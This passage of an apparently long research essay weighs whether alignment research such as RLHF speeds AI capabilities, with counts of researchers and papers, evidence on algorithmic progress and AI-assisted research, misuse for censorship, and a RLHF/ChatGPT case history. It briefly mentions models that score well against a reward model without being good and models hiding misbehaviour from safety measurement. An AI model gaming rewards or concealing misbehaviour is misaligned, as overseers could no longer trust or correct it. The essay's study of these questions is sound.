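Parfit also discusses cases where several people each do enough alone to cause a harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither makes a difference to whether he dies. In 1984 Parfit held that both act wrongly because they kill him together. The companies in Ngo's account of ChatGPT were in a similar position, if each was right to expect that a rival would soon launch a similar product.

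In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit withdrew his appeal to what people do together. He now thought it enough for each person to weigh an act's possible good and bad effects by their likelihood. He also observed that people can seldom be sure that others will bring about the harm anyway. If a company is 90% confident that a rival will launch at once, and thinks its own restraint would otherwise cause a year's delay, the expected delay from its restraint is about 36 days. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson denied that judging acts one at a time was a mistake, while Ben Eggleston defended Parfit's original position.

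The two views have similar practical implications for alignment researchers. Under the earlier view, they should consider the combined effect of everyone who relies on the dilution argument. Under the later one, they should ask how confident they are that others would have done the same work, given that those others may be making the same calculation.

### Counting both crowds the same way

Spillover looks alarming when the capabilities crowd is small, but it should be compared with the progress made on alignment. A commenter on *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* offers a picture from a conversation with Andrew Critch, in which AI research fills two fuel tanks, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Many pieces of research add to both in different proportions, and humanity loses if the capabilities tank fills first, so the important question is whether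 alignment gains on capabilities.

The formula also applies to the alignment tank. All of an alignment researcher's work presumably counts towards alignment, so s is 1, while k stays at 0.5. The table shows how a year of work affects each tank, depending on whom the crowd includes. b is 1 in every row.

| How the crowds are counted | Alignment advances by | Capabilities advance by |
|---|---|---|
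| Everyone in both fields (300 and 300,000) | 15 hours | 26 seconds |
| Everyone in alignment (300), only close colleagues in capabilities (10) | 15 hours | 9 days |
| Only close colleagues in both fields (10 and 10) | 18 days | 9 days |

The same alignment research can look helpful or harmful depending on whom we count in each field. If we count everyone in both fields, the work seems to help alignment about 2,000 times as much as capabilities. If we narrow only the capabilities crowd, it seems to do far more harm than good. If we narrow both crowds to ten people, alignment comes out nine days ahead.

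Readers can easily make the mistake of the mixed comparison, because it seems natural to compare Steiner's figure of ten with his figure of 300. Steiner did not make it himself, and he seems to have seen the symmetry, since he remarked that alignment researchers are few as well. But he adjusted only the crowd of 300,000 for relevance, and not all of the 300 people in alignment work on robustness for superintelligent AI either.

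Counting everyone in both fields is consistent, but it probably makes alignment research look better than it is. It assumes the work is no more relevant to powerful AI than the average of what 300,000 people do, an assumption Steiner reasonably rejects. The narrow comparison depends on how important the problem is to alignment and to capabilities. If robustness is a tenth of what alignment still needs and a hundredth of what capabilities still need, a year's work advances alignment by nearly two days and capabilities by about two hours. If those fractions are swapped, capabilities gain nearly a day and alignment about four hours. The fact that few people work on a problem is therefore not enough to show that the work does net harm. The researcher also needs some reason to think the problem matters more for building powerful AI than for making it safe.

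Adding up days in this way assumes that all spillover pushes towards the same outcome and differs only in amount. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, disagrees and holds that the direction of a contribution matters, not its size. The assumption is clearly wrong when the danger depends on who can use a method.

### When a particular actor has the method

In the cases so far, the harm comes from powerful AI arriving sooner, and a large crowd dilutes one person's effect on when it arrives. But an alignment method could also help a particular government, company or criminal do harm with AI that already exists. If a dictator uses a method to control what a country's chatbots will discuss, the harm does not shrink in proportion to the 300,000 other people working in AI.

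Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. An AGI with the wrong goals might take power from humanity, but one that reliably does what its operators want could let them take power instead. They would need it to follow their instructions faithfully to carry out a long plan, such as setting up a dictatorship. Alignment research aims to make AGI follow instructions this faithfully, so preventing a takeover by AGI may enable a takeover by its operators.

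They then ask which methods someone could misuse, and who could do it. RLHF can train a model towards whatever its trainers prefer, including goals that most people would find appalling. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, can make a model less honest, for example, as well as more honest. The people best placed to use these methods are those who build the models or who control the builders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the creators of constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback in training with feedback from a model, as acknowledging that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

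AI need not serve whoever controls it. Developers could align an AGI with the interests of everyone whose welfare matters morally, or give it the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment therefore does not by definition lead to misuse. They doubt that this removes the risk in practice, because a small amount of further training can undo a model's good behaviour, and the methods that instilled the original goals can also replace them. Buyers may also not want an assistant that refuses instructions. An AI with such goals would be safe from both dangers, but people could still use the published methods to build another kind.

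They are more optimistic about measures such as independent risk assessments before a model's release, which could reduce both risks. They also think robustness research has no comparably direct route to catastrophic misuse, since it makes a system's behaviour more stable without giving it new goals, and could help a model withstand attempts to misuse it. Robustness was Steiner's main example of research that might speed up dangerous AI, yet it can look fairly safe when the worry is misuse. An estimate of the speed-up is therefore little help in estimating the risk of misuse, and vice versa.

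*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes a similar argument about censorship that is already happening. The techniques used to train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions are also used to train it to refuse questions about a massacre. The techniques do not determine whose values the model follows, and governments and the companies that train large models are in the strongest position to choose those values. Ball and Hackemann describe how a model can be censored at every stage of development. A company can leave material out of the training data, reward the model for approved answers, or add hidden instructions and filters once the model is in use.

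The main example is China. Its internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can do something similar. After Elon Musk publicly objected to some answers from Grok, his company's chatbot, its tone changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

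Ball and Hackemann consider the reply that censors have other means. A government can ban a model, and China already keeps Western ones out. This weakens the case against some alignment methods, particularly since several techniques in their examples are crude. Censors would have keyword filtering anyway, since it is older than alignment research. But a ban doesn't give a government its own chatbot that will discuss almost anything except the forbidden subjects. That requires fine control over a model's behaviour, which alignment researchers are trying to improve. Ball and Hackemann also discuss legal protections, but point out that these depend on courts and governments willing to enforce them, and that American law may even protect companies that slant their own models. They don't want alignment research to stop, since unaligned models can do serious harm too. They want researchers to consider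 misuse, and outside auditors to be able to check what values a model has learned.

The number of people working on AI can still matter here, but only indirectly. If a dozen other groups have already published methods that would serve a censor equally well, one more method makes little difference. The relevant crowd is the set of sources this actor could use, and the relevant lead time is how long the actor would otherwise have waited for an equally good method. A government with skilled engineers may not wait long, but a small group with a stolen model could depend entirely on what others publish.

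### Conditions for dilution

The dilution argument is a good reason to disregard the spillover from a piece of alignment research if all of these conditions hold:

1. The harm in question is that powerful AI arrives sooner, and not that a particular actor gains a method.
2. Many other people are working on the same problem, after weighting them by relevance, or the problem accounts for very little of the progress towards powerful AI.
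3. Other groups would soon have found the same result, or something else would have delayed powerful AI anyway.
4. Nothing suggests that the work is one of the rare contributions that account for much of the progress.
5. The total spillover from everyone who could make the same argument is also small.
6. The work advances alignment by more than it advances capabilities, with both crowds counted in the same way.

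## Counting the people and papers in the crowd

Steiner's figures of 300 alignment researchers and 300,000 AI workers were rough guesses, and both fields have grown since. Alignment researchers are still outnumbered, but by how much depends on whether one counts people or papers.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, and another 500 on AI policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate of technical staff for 2022 was 300. He listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta five.

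The figure of 600 is probably too low. It covers only full-time safety teams, so it misses lab employees who sometimes work on safety. One reader put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards and calculated that if the pattern continued, the true number would be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from a simpler method, which assumes that an organisation has always had as many staff as it has now.

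Counting papers gives a very different ratio. In 2026, a team used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into four classes, including AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Measure | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety researchers | 300 | 600 (2025) |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 48 of 4,998 | 999 of 11,979 (2026, without NeurIPS) |
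| Other papers for each safety paper | 103 | 11 |

Steiner's ratio was 1,000 AI workers to each alignment researcher. Counting papers instead of people cuts that ratio by a factor of ten for 2022, and growth in safety research since then has cut it by another factor of nine. The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference, because safety's share of papers has been similar at all three conferences.

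### What the classifier counts as safety

The safety class covers research on misaligned AI and on the most capable models. Fairness has its own class, and truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI share another. Everything else counts as general capabilities, including the research on narrow applications that Ngo thinks people should leave out of the comparison. So not all of the 11 other papers for each safety paper bring powerful AI closer.

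The team adjusted its instructions to the model until the results seemed fair by the team's own criteria, and published the model's reasoning for every paper. It did not report an error rate from checking a sample against human judgement, and it concedes that the classes have fuzzy borders. A modest error rate can't explain the growth in safety's share from 1% to 8%, but authors may also have become more eager to mention safety in their abstracts.

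Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that McAleese would count. The team looked for links between the papers and a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found them for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could check. The remaining papers from 2026, around 800, had no visible connection to the dedicated field, though the team estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links. If each had five authors, the average in the small sample of 2022 papers described earlier, they had about 4,000 authors in total, with some people counted more than once.

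Many of those authors may have no particular concern about superintelligent AI. Training a model to follow instructions is now a routine part of building one, and the classifier put 457 papers under "alignment training". Christiano's premise that alignment researchers are not trying to speed AI up may not be true of the people who wrote those papers.

The new ratio weakens the dilution argument's conclusion about the total spillover from alignment research, but not its conclusion about a single researcher. In the opening illustration, one AI worker in a hundred did alignment research, and removing all the alignment researchers delayed progress by two days over a decade. With the 2026 share of papers and the same discounts, the delay would be about 16 days. A single researcher's share of the total has shrunk, because there are now far more papers of both kinds.

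### The capabilities researchers

A comparable headcount for capabilities research is harder to find. One of McAleese's readers cited data suggesting that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety researchers. If so, the share of researchers dedicated to safety is shrinking, even though safety papers make up a growing share of the field's output.

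If the 11,979 conference papers from 2026 average five authors each, they have about 60,000 author places. This is a rough ceiling on the number of people who publish at these conferences, because productive researchers fill several places. Most of the 300,000 people in Steiner's starting figure must therefore be people who do not publish there, either because they build products or because their employers keep their research private.

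Even a rough count of researchers at the frontier labs is uncertain. A lab's total staff would be a poor substitute, because it includes people in sales, policy and administration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they employ, and that outside groups estimate the number from public sources in the meantime. It also recommends that companies measure progress in safety and capabilities research separately.

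### Repeating the count for one subfield

Steiner counted about 50 papers on robustness at ICML 2022 and guessed that ten of them mattered for superintelligent AI. That guess can be checked against the classification, which found only 48 safety papers on any topic across all three conferences that year. It must therefore have excluded most of the robustness papers that Steiner counted at ICML alone. ICML accepted about a quarter of the papers at the three conferences, so its proportional share of the 48 would be about 12. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic in those years, but it cannot have accounted for all 12.

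Steiner's ten therefore looks slightly high by this standard, but the classifier checked whether a paper was about safety, while Steiner wanted to know whether it would help someone build a superintelligent AI. A paper on training very large models to handle unfamiliar data might help with that without mentioning safety.

The number of papers on each topic in 2026 has to be estimated, because the headline totals by topic combine all years. The classifier found 657 safety papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness, and 43% of all safety papers are from 2026. If each topic's share had stayed constant, ICLR and ICML 2026 would each have had about 140 papers on interpretability and about 65 on adversarial robustness. The robustness figure is probably too high, since interpretability overtook robustness in 2023 and newer topics have grown from almost nothing. Repeating Steiner's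 count exactly would require the papers from a single conference, sorted by his broader idea of robustness.

If a fifth of the interpretability papers are relevant to powerful AI, as Steiner assumed for robustness, one conference now has 28 relevant papers. That is nearly three times his figure of ten, but still small. This is also the wrong crowd to count when judging the spillover from interpretability, which goes to people who want to design stronger models. A count of safety papers does not show how many of those people are working on the same problem by other means.

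### How few advances account for most of the gains

All these counts weight papers equally. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has said that most papers do not advance the frontier, and there is now experimental evidence on how concentrated the gains have been.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A new method is f times as efficient as an old one if it reaches the same level of performance with 1/f as much computing.

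Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most components made little difference, and none doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the network's overall design, gives an improvement of 21.7 times, but together they improved efficiency by only 7.9 times. This supports Christiano's premise about diminishing returns, since an improvement added less when others were already in place.

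The much larger gains came from two changes whose value grows with scale. One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

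The other change corrected a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that it gave too little weight to data and trained a model called Chinchilla to show this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the correction at 3.7 times for 2023 budgets.

Together with the smaller improvements, these changes bring the total gain to 3,360 times. Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, so that two successive tenfold gains count equally. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two changes together account for 88%.

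These percentages depend on a long extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. A small error in estimating how quickly the LSTM falls behind becomes a large error at the scale of 2023 models. The total is also a factor of 6.5 short of the 22,000 it was meant to explain, and some of the missing gain may come from many small advances that nobody tested.

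Better training data is an obvious candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the publicly known training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. They tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The period they studied begins after the Transformer arrived, so the result does not contradict the finding that the Transformer mattered most before 2023. It suggests that later progress has been less concentrated, because improving data involves many separate efforts to collect, extract and filter text.

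Gundlach and colleagues measured only the efficiency of initial training. For spillover from alignment research, their most important omission is methods that make a trained model more useful. They name constitutional AI, a method from alignment research, as an example, and RLHF is left out for the same reason. If alignment research has contributed mostly through such methods, a study of this kind would miss most of that contribution.

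Even with these reservations, the findings make it implausible that all papers contribute about equally. Tens of thousands of papers appeared at the main conferences, but a handful of changes produced most of the measured gains. A typical paper, whether on alignment or capabilities, probably adds nothing to the frontier. A possible breakthrough should therefore be compared with the work of the few groups that might have produced the same one.

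### Who can find or test an advance

An advance that helps much only in large training runs is hard to recognise in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university group that tested it at the smaller size might reasonably give up on it.

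More groups can therefore come up with an idea than can find out whether it matters. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers with the most computing power gain the most from such advances. At the smallest scales they studied, a decade of better algorithms may have helped less than a decade of better hardware.

This makes an alignment researcher without much computing power less likely to turn a published method into a breakthrough, but a frontier lab can still pick up the method and test it at scale. An alignment researcher inside such a lab is one of a small number of people who can both propose a change and see what it does to a very large model. The relevant crowd for that researcher is a few labs, even if thousands of papers appear elsewhere.

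Those labs' models are close in capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale. The ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the gap between the first and the tenth was about four months of progress. This is some evidence that lead times at the frontier are short. It is indirect, because two labs can reach the same level through different advances, and each might have needed years to make the other's advances on its own.

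Algorithms look even more important in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026). Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although computing may still be the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

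This seems to conflict with the suggestion by Gundlach and colleagues that rising computing budgets may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. As a lab trains larger Transformers, their advantage over LSTMs grows even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one such series of models would show gains of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and none when compared with a recent Transformer. Their evidence also ends in 2023, before labs began training models extensively to reason through problems. If recent models have improved without much larger training runs, more of the improvement must come from new ideas.

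Kaplan's statement both weakens and strengthens the dilution argument. It weakens the argument because, if ideas drive progress more than chips do, a useful idea from alignment research saves more time. Spillover would hardly matter if dangerous AI had to wait for new hardware, as one of Steiner's critics had argued, but that wait now looks less likely.

On the other hand, if a frontier model needs less computing than outsiders believed, more organisations can test an advance properly. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that groups with modest computing, unmonitored by governments, could soon use published algorithms to build powerful AI. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably did use more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of groups that can test an advance may therefore be growing, but it is still far below the number that publish.

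### Research that labs keep secret

A count of papers misses whatever companies do not publish. The clearest recent evidence of how much they withhold comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

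Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things that would help its competitors progress faster if they knew them too. The labs also have models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that one can see Anthropic's recent acceleration only by including its unreleased models.

Counting papers understates the size of the crowd when some groups work in secret. Suppose that five labs work on a problem in secret and five universities publish their work on it. Someone who counts papers will see a crowd of five. For an alignment researcher who wants to know whether anyone else is about to find a result, the right number is ten, because a lab may find it without telling anyone. A lab may even have the result already, in which case the researcher's lead time for that lab is zero.

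When the question is how much a published paper helps one lab, the count is about six groups, because the lab can use its own work and that of the five universities but not what the other four labs keep secret. A published alignment method is one of only a few outside sources of ideas for each lab, and all five labs can use it at once. Secrecy makes a paper count too low in both cases, but it also makes a full headcount too high for judging how much published work helps each lab.

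The lab furthest ahead probably gains least from published alignment research, since it is the most likely to have found the same results already. Labs further behind gain more. That could bring dangerous AI closer even if the leader learns nothing from the research, because more developers could build it and their progress could push the leader to move faster. An alignment researcher who works inside a lab and doesn't publish avoids helping the other labs, but any benefit to capabilities then goes entirely to one of the few organisations that can exploit it fully.

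Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that labs could report: how much of their AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems, and how the lab divides its computing between uses. These figures would give a better idea of how much effort goes into a lab's unpublished work, though they would not reveal which results the lab has already found.

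### Counting AI systems as researchers

AI systems do a growing share of the labs' research, but headcounts don't include them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

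The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks produced figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

The writer nostalgebraist gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training later, on a large scale. METR itself thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has sustained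 it since.

Evidence from the researchers' output avoids this problem but has others. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the value of their research then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result changes little if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

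But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may use it for things that are barely worth doing. Allowing for these problems, Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, but noted that some colleagues disagreed. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their own work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even these estimates were too high.

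A lab's progress rises by less than its researchers' productivity, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa quotes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times as much labour gives 1.8 times the progress.

An alignment researcher's share of the work stays the same only if AI helps everyone equally, and it probably does not. Labs can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a lot of capabilities research consists of such tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested models on less checkable work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable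 Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research.

Chan and colleagues expect a similar imbalance for another reason. Researchers can measure whether a model has become more capable, but they may struggle to tell whether it has become safer if it hides its misbehaviour. Without a reliable measure of safety, neither people nor AI systems can improve it by trial and error.

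If AI multiplies the output of capabilities researchers by 2.8 but that of an alignment researcher by only 1.4, a crowd of ten becomes equivalent to a crowd of 20, and the nine days saved in the earlier example fall to about four and a half. In this case, AI assistance strengthens the dilution argument for the individual. But it also leaves alignment further behind, so a smaller spillover per person doesn't mean the situation is improving.

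The number of separate groups may not grow at all. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can run as many copies of an automated researcher in parallel as its computing power allows, which favours the labs that already have the most. Copies of one model are also likely to try similar things, much like Trammell's hundred Einsteins. A lab with 10,000 automated researchers might do an enormous amount of work and still count as one searcher, or a few, when an alignment researcher asks who else would have found a particular result. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of people. As that share rises, a headcount becomes a worse measure of the size of the crowd.

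Automated research also creates a new route for spillover. An alignment method that makes AI agents follow a researcher's instructions more faithfully over a long project would help them with every problem they work on, from robustness to chip design. In the earlier formula, b could be close to 1 for such a method, compared with perhaps a hundredth for an ordinary result about robustness. The crowd for this work is everyone trying to make research agents more reliable, and the labs have strong commercial reasons to assign many of their own people to it.

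## Case history: learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-known alignment method to have become commercial. Christiano used the dilution argument to defend his work on it, but four months later, in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner called RLHF a counterexample. It turned out to be economically valuable, yet Christiano had worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers got to it. Whether this refutes the dilution argument depends on how soon those researchers would have developed it without him, and on how much of the AI boom that followed came from RLHF rather than OpenAI's other work.

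### From proposal to product

Christiano published his first post on the idea in 2015. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay from the same line of research, notes that developers usually trained a question-answering system on a database of questions and human answers. This method treats any answer that differs from the human one as worthless, even if it is good, and pushes the system to imitate people even where it could do better. Asking people to score the system's own answers avoids both problems, but it is expensive because the answers change as the system learns and the new ones need scoring too. The essay suggests training a second model to predict the scores and using its predictions to train the first. It also suggests that people might compare answers instead of grading them, since graders would have to keep adjusting their standards as the system improved.

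Christiano says most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. When he started full time at OpenAI that year, he considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

The result was a joint project with DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI staff also spent two hours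 writing a formula to reward backflips, but it produced a clumsier backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described the project as the work of the company's safety team.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that communicating goals in this way would help with misaligned AI. From the start, they also wrote that it could greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning.

Applying it to language took longer. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford tried it on an LSTM, but the results were not promising enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up in 2020 trained models to summarise text, and by then the method looked ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to deploy it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, a year before the first major product appeared.

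### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

That product was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised training, and involves no reinforcement learning.
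2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each response a number.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts without human help. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

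The second step turns rankings into numbers by treating each ranking as a set of pairs. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

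A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to give answers that score well without being good. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grew as the model moved away from the version produced in the first step.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers put well-chosen examples in GPT-3's prompt. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

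The contractors judged how helpful the answers were on the kinds of prompts customers sent, so their preferences don't show that RLHF is worth a hundredfold increase in size. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Much of the improvement came from getting the model to attempt the task at all, and nothing suggests that the small model acquired the large one's knowledge. RLHF made the models worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. The drop in made-up information looks more like a gain in ability. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

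Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They also wanted alignment to reduce performance as little as possible, because developers might otherwise leave it out. A method that meets this standard also appeals to companies with no interest in alignment, so its success as alignment research is hard to separate from its spillover into capabilities.

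### ChatGPT and the money that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four people who worked on ChatGPT recalled their surprise at its popularity. It used the same underlying model as a recent version of InstructGPT and was trained in a similar way, with conversations added. John Schulman said its scores on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of its predecessors, but it was more accessible and easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that customers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year, and said the team had made ChatGPT "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

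Within about three months, OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, and Heaven was describing a "gold rush" around large language models. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed mainly about how much of this was due to RLHF.

Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was confused to read this just after ChatGPT's success, because RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

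Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. If every important event received that much credit, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment, since OpenAI's existence, the Transformer, GPT-3 and Google's decisions about its own models also affected it. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion.

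Part of the disagreement also disappeared once Habryka explained what he was counting. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Another commenter doubted the total. If four technology companies each spent $50 billion, then at plausible salaries and equipment costs each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies together spent about $50 billion. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending and much harder to attribute to one chatbot.

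The two men then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment might bring it forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to 16 weeks. He guessed that each extra dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other money in AI, because much of it would go more directly toward that goal. He saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried about the number of companies in the race, which an estimate in weeks only partly captures.

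These estimates are for the release of a product. OpenAI could have developed RLHF and kept its chatbot private, or released one trained another way. To get an estimate for RLHF, we have to multiply each estimate by RLHF's share of the credit, and the two disagree more about that share than about ChatGPT.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
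| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |
| Time saved by RLHF through ChatGPT | Little | At least 4–8 weeks |

The bottom row follows from the first two, but neither Christiano nor Habryka gave it as an estimate. All the figures are guesses by people with a stake in the argument. Christiano was defending work he had led, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

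### What a few days implies about the crowd

In a footnote he added later, Christiano makes a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

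The two figures agree. If a few tenths of a percent means 0.3%, then 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days. In the earlier formula for time saved, adding 0.3% to total progress is equivalent to one more person joining a crowd of about 330, assuming no duplication and that all of the work counts towards capabilities. A range of 0.2% to 0.5% gives a crowd of 200 to 500.

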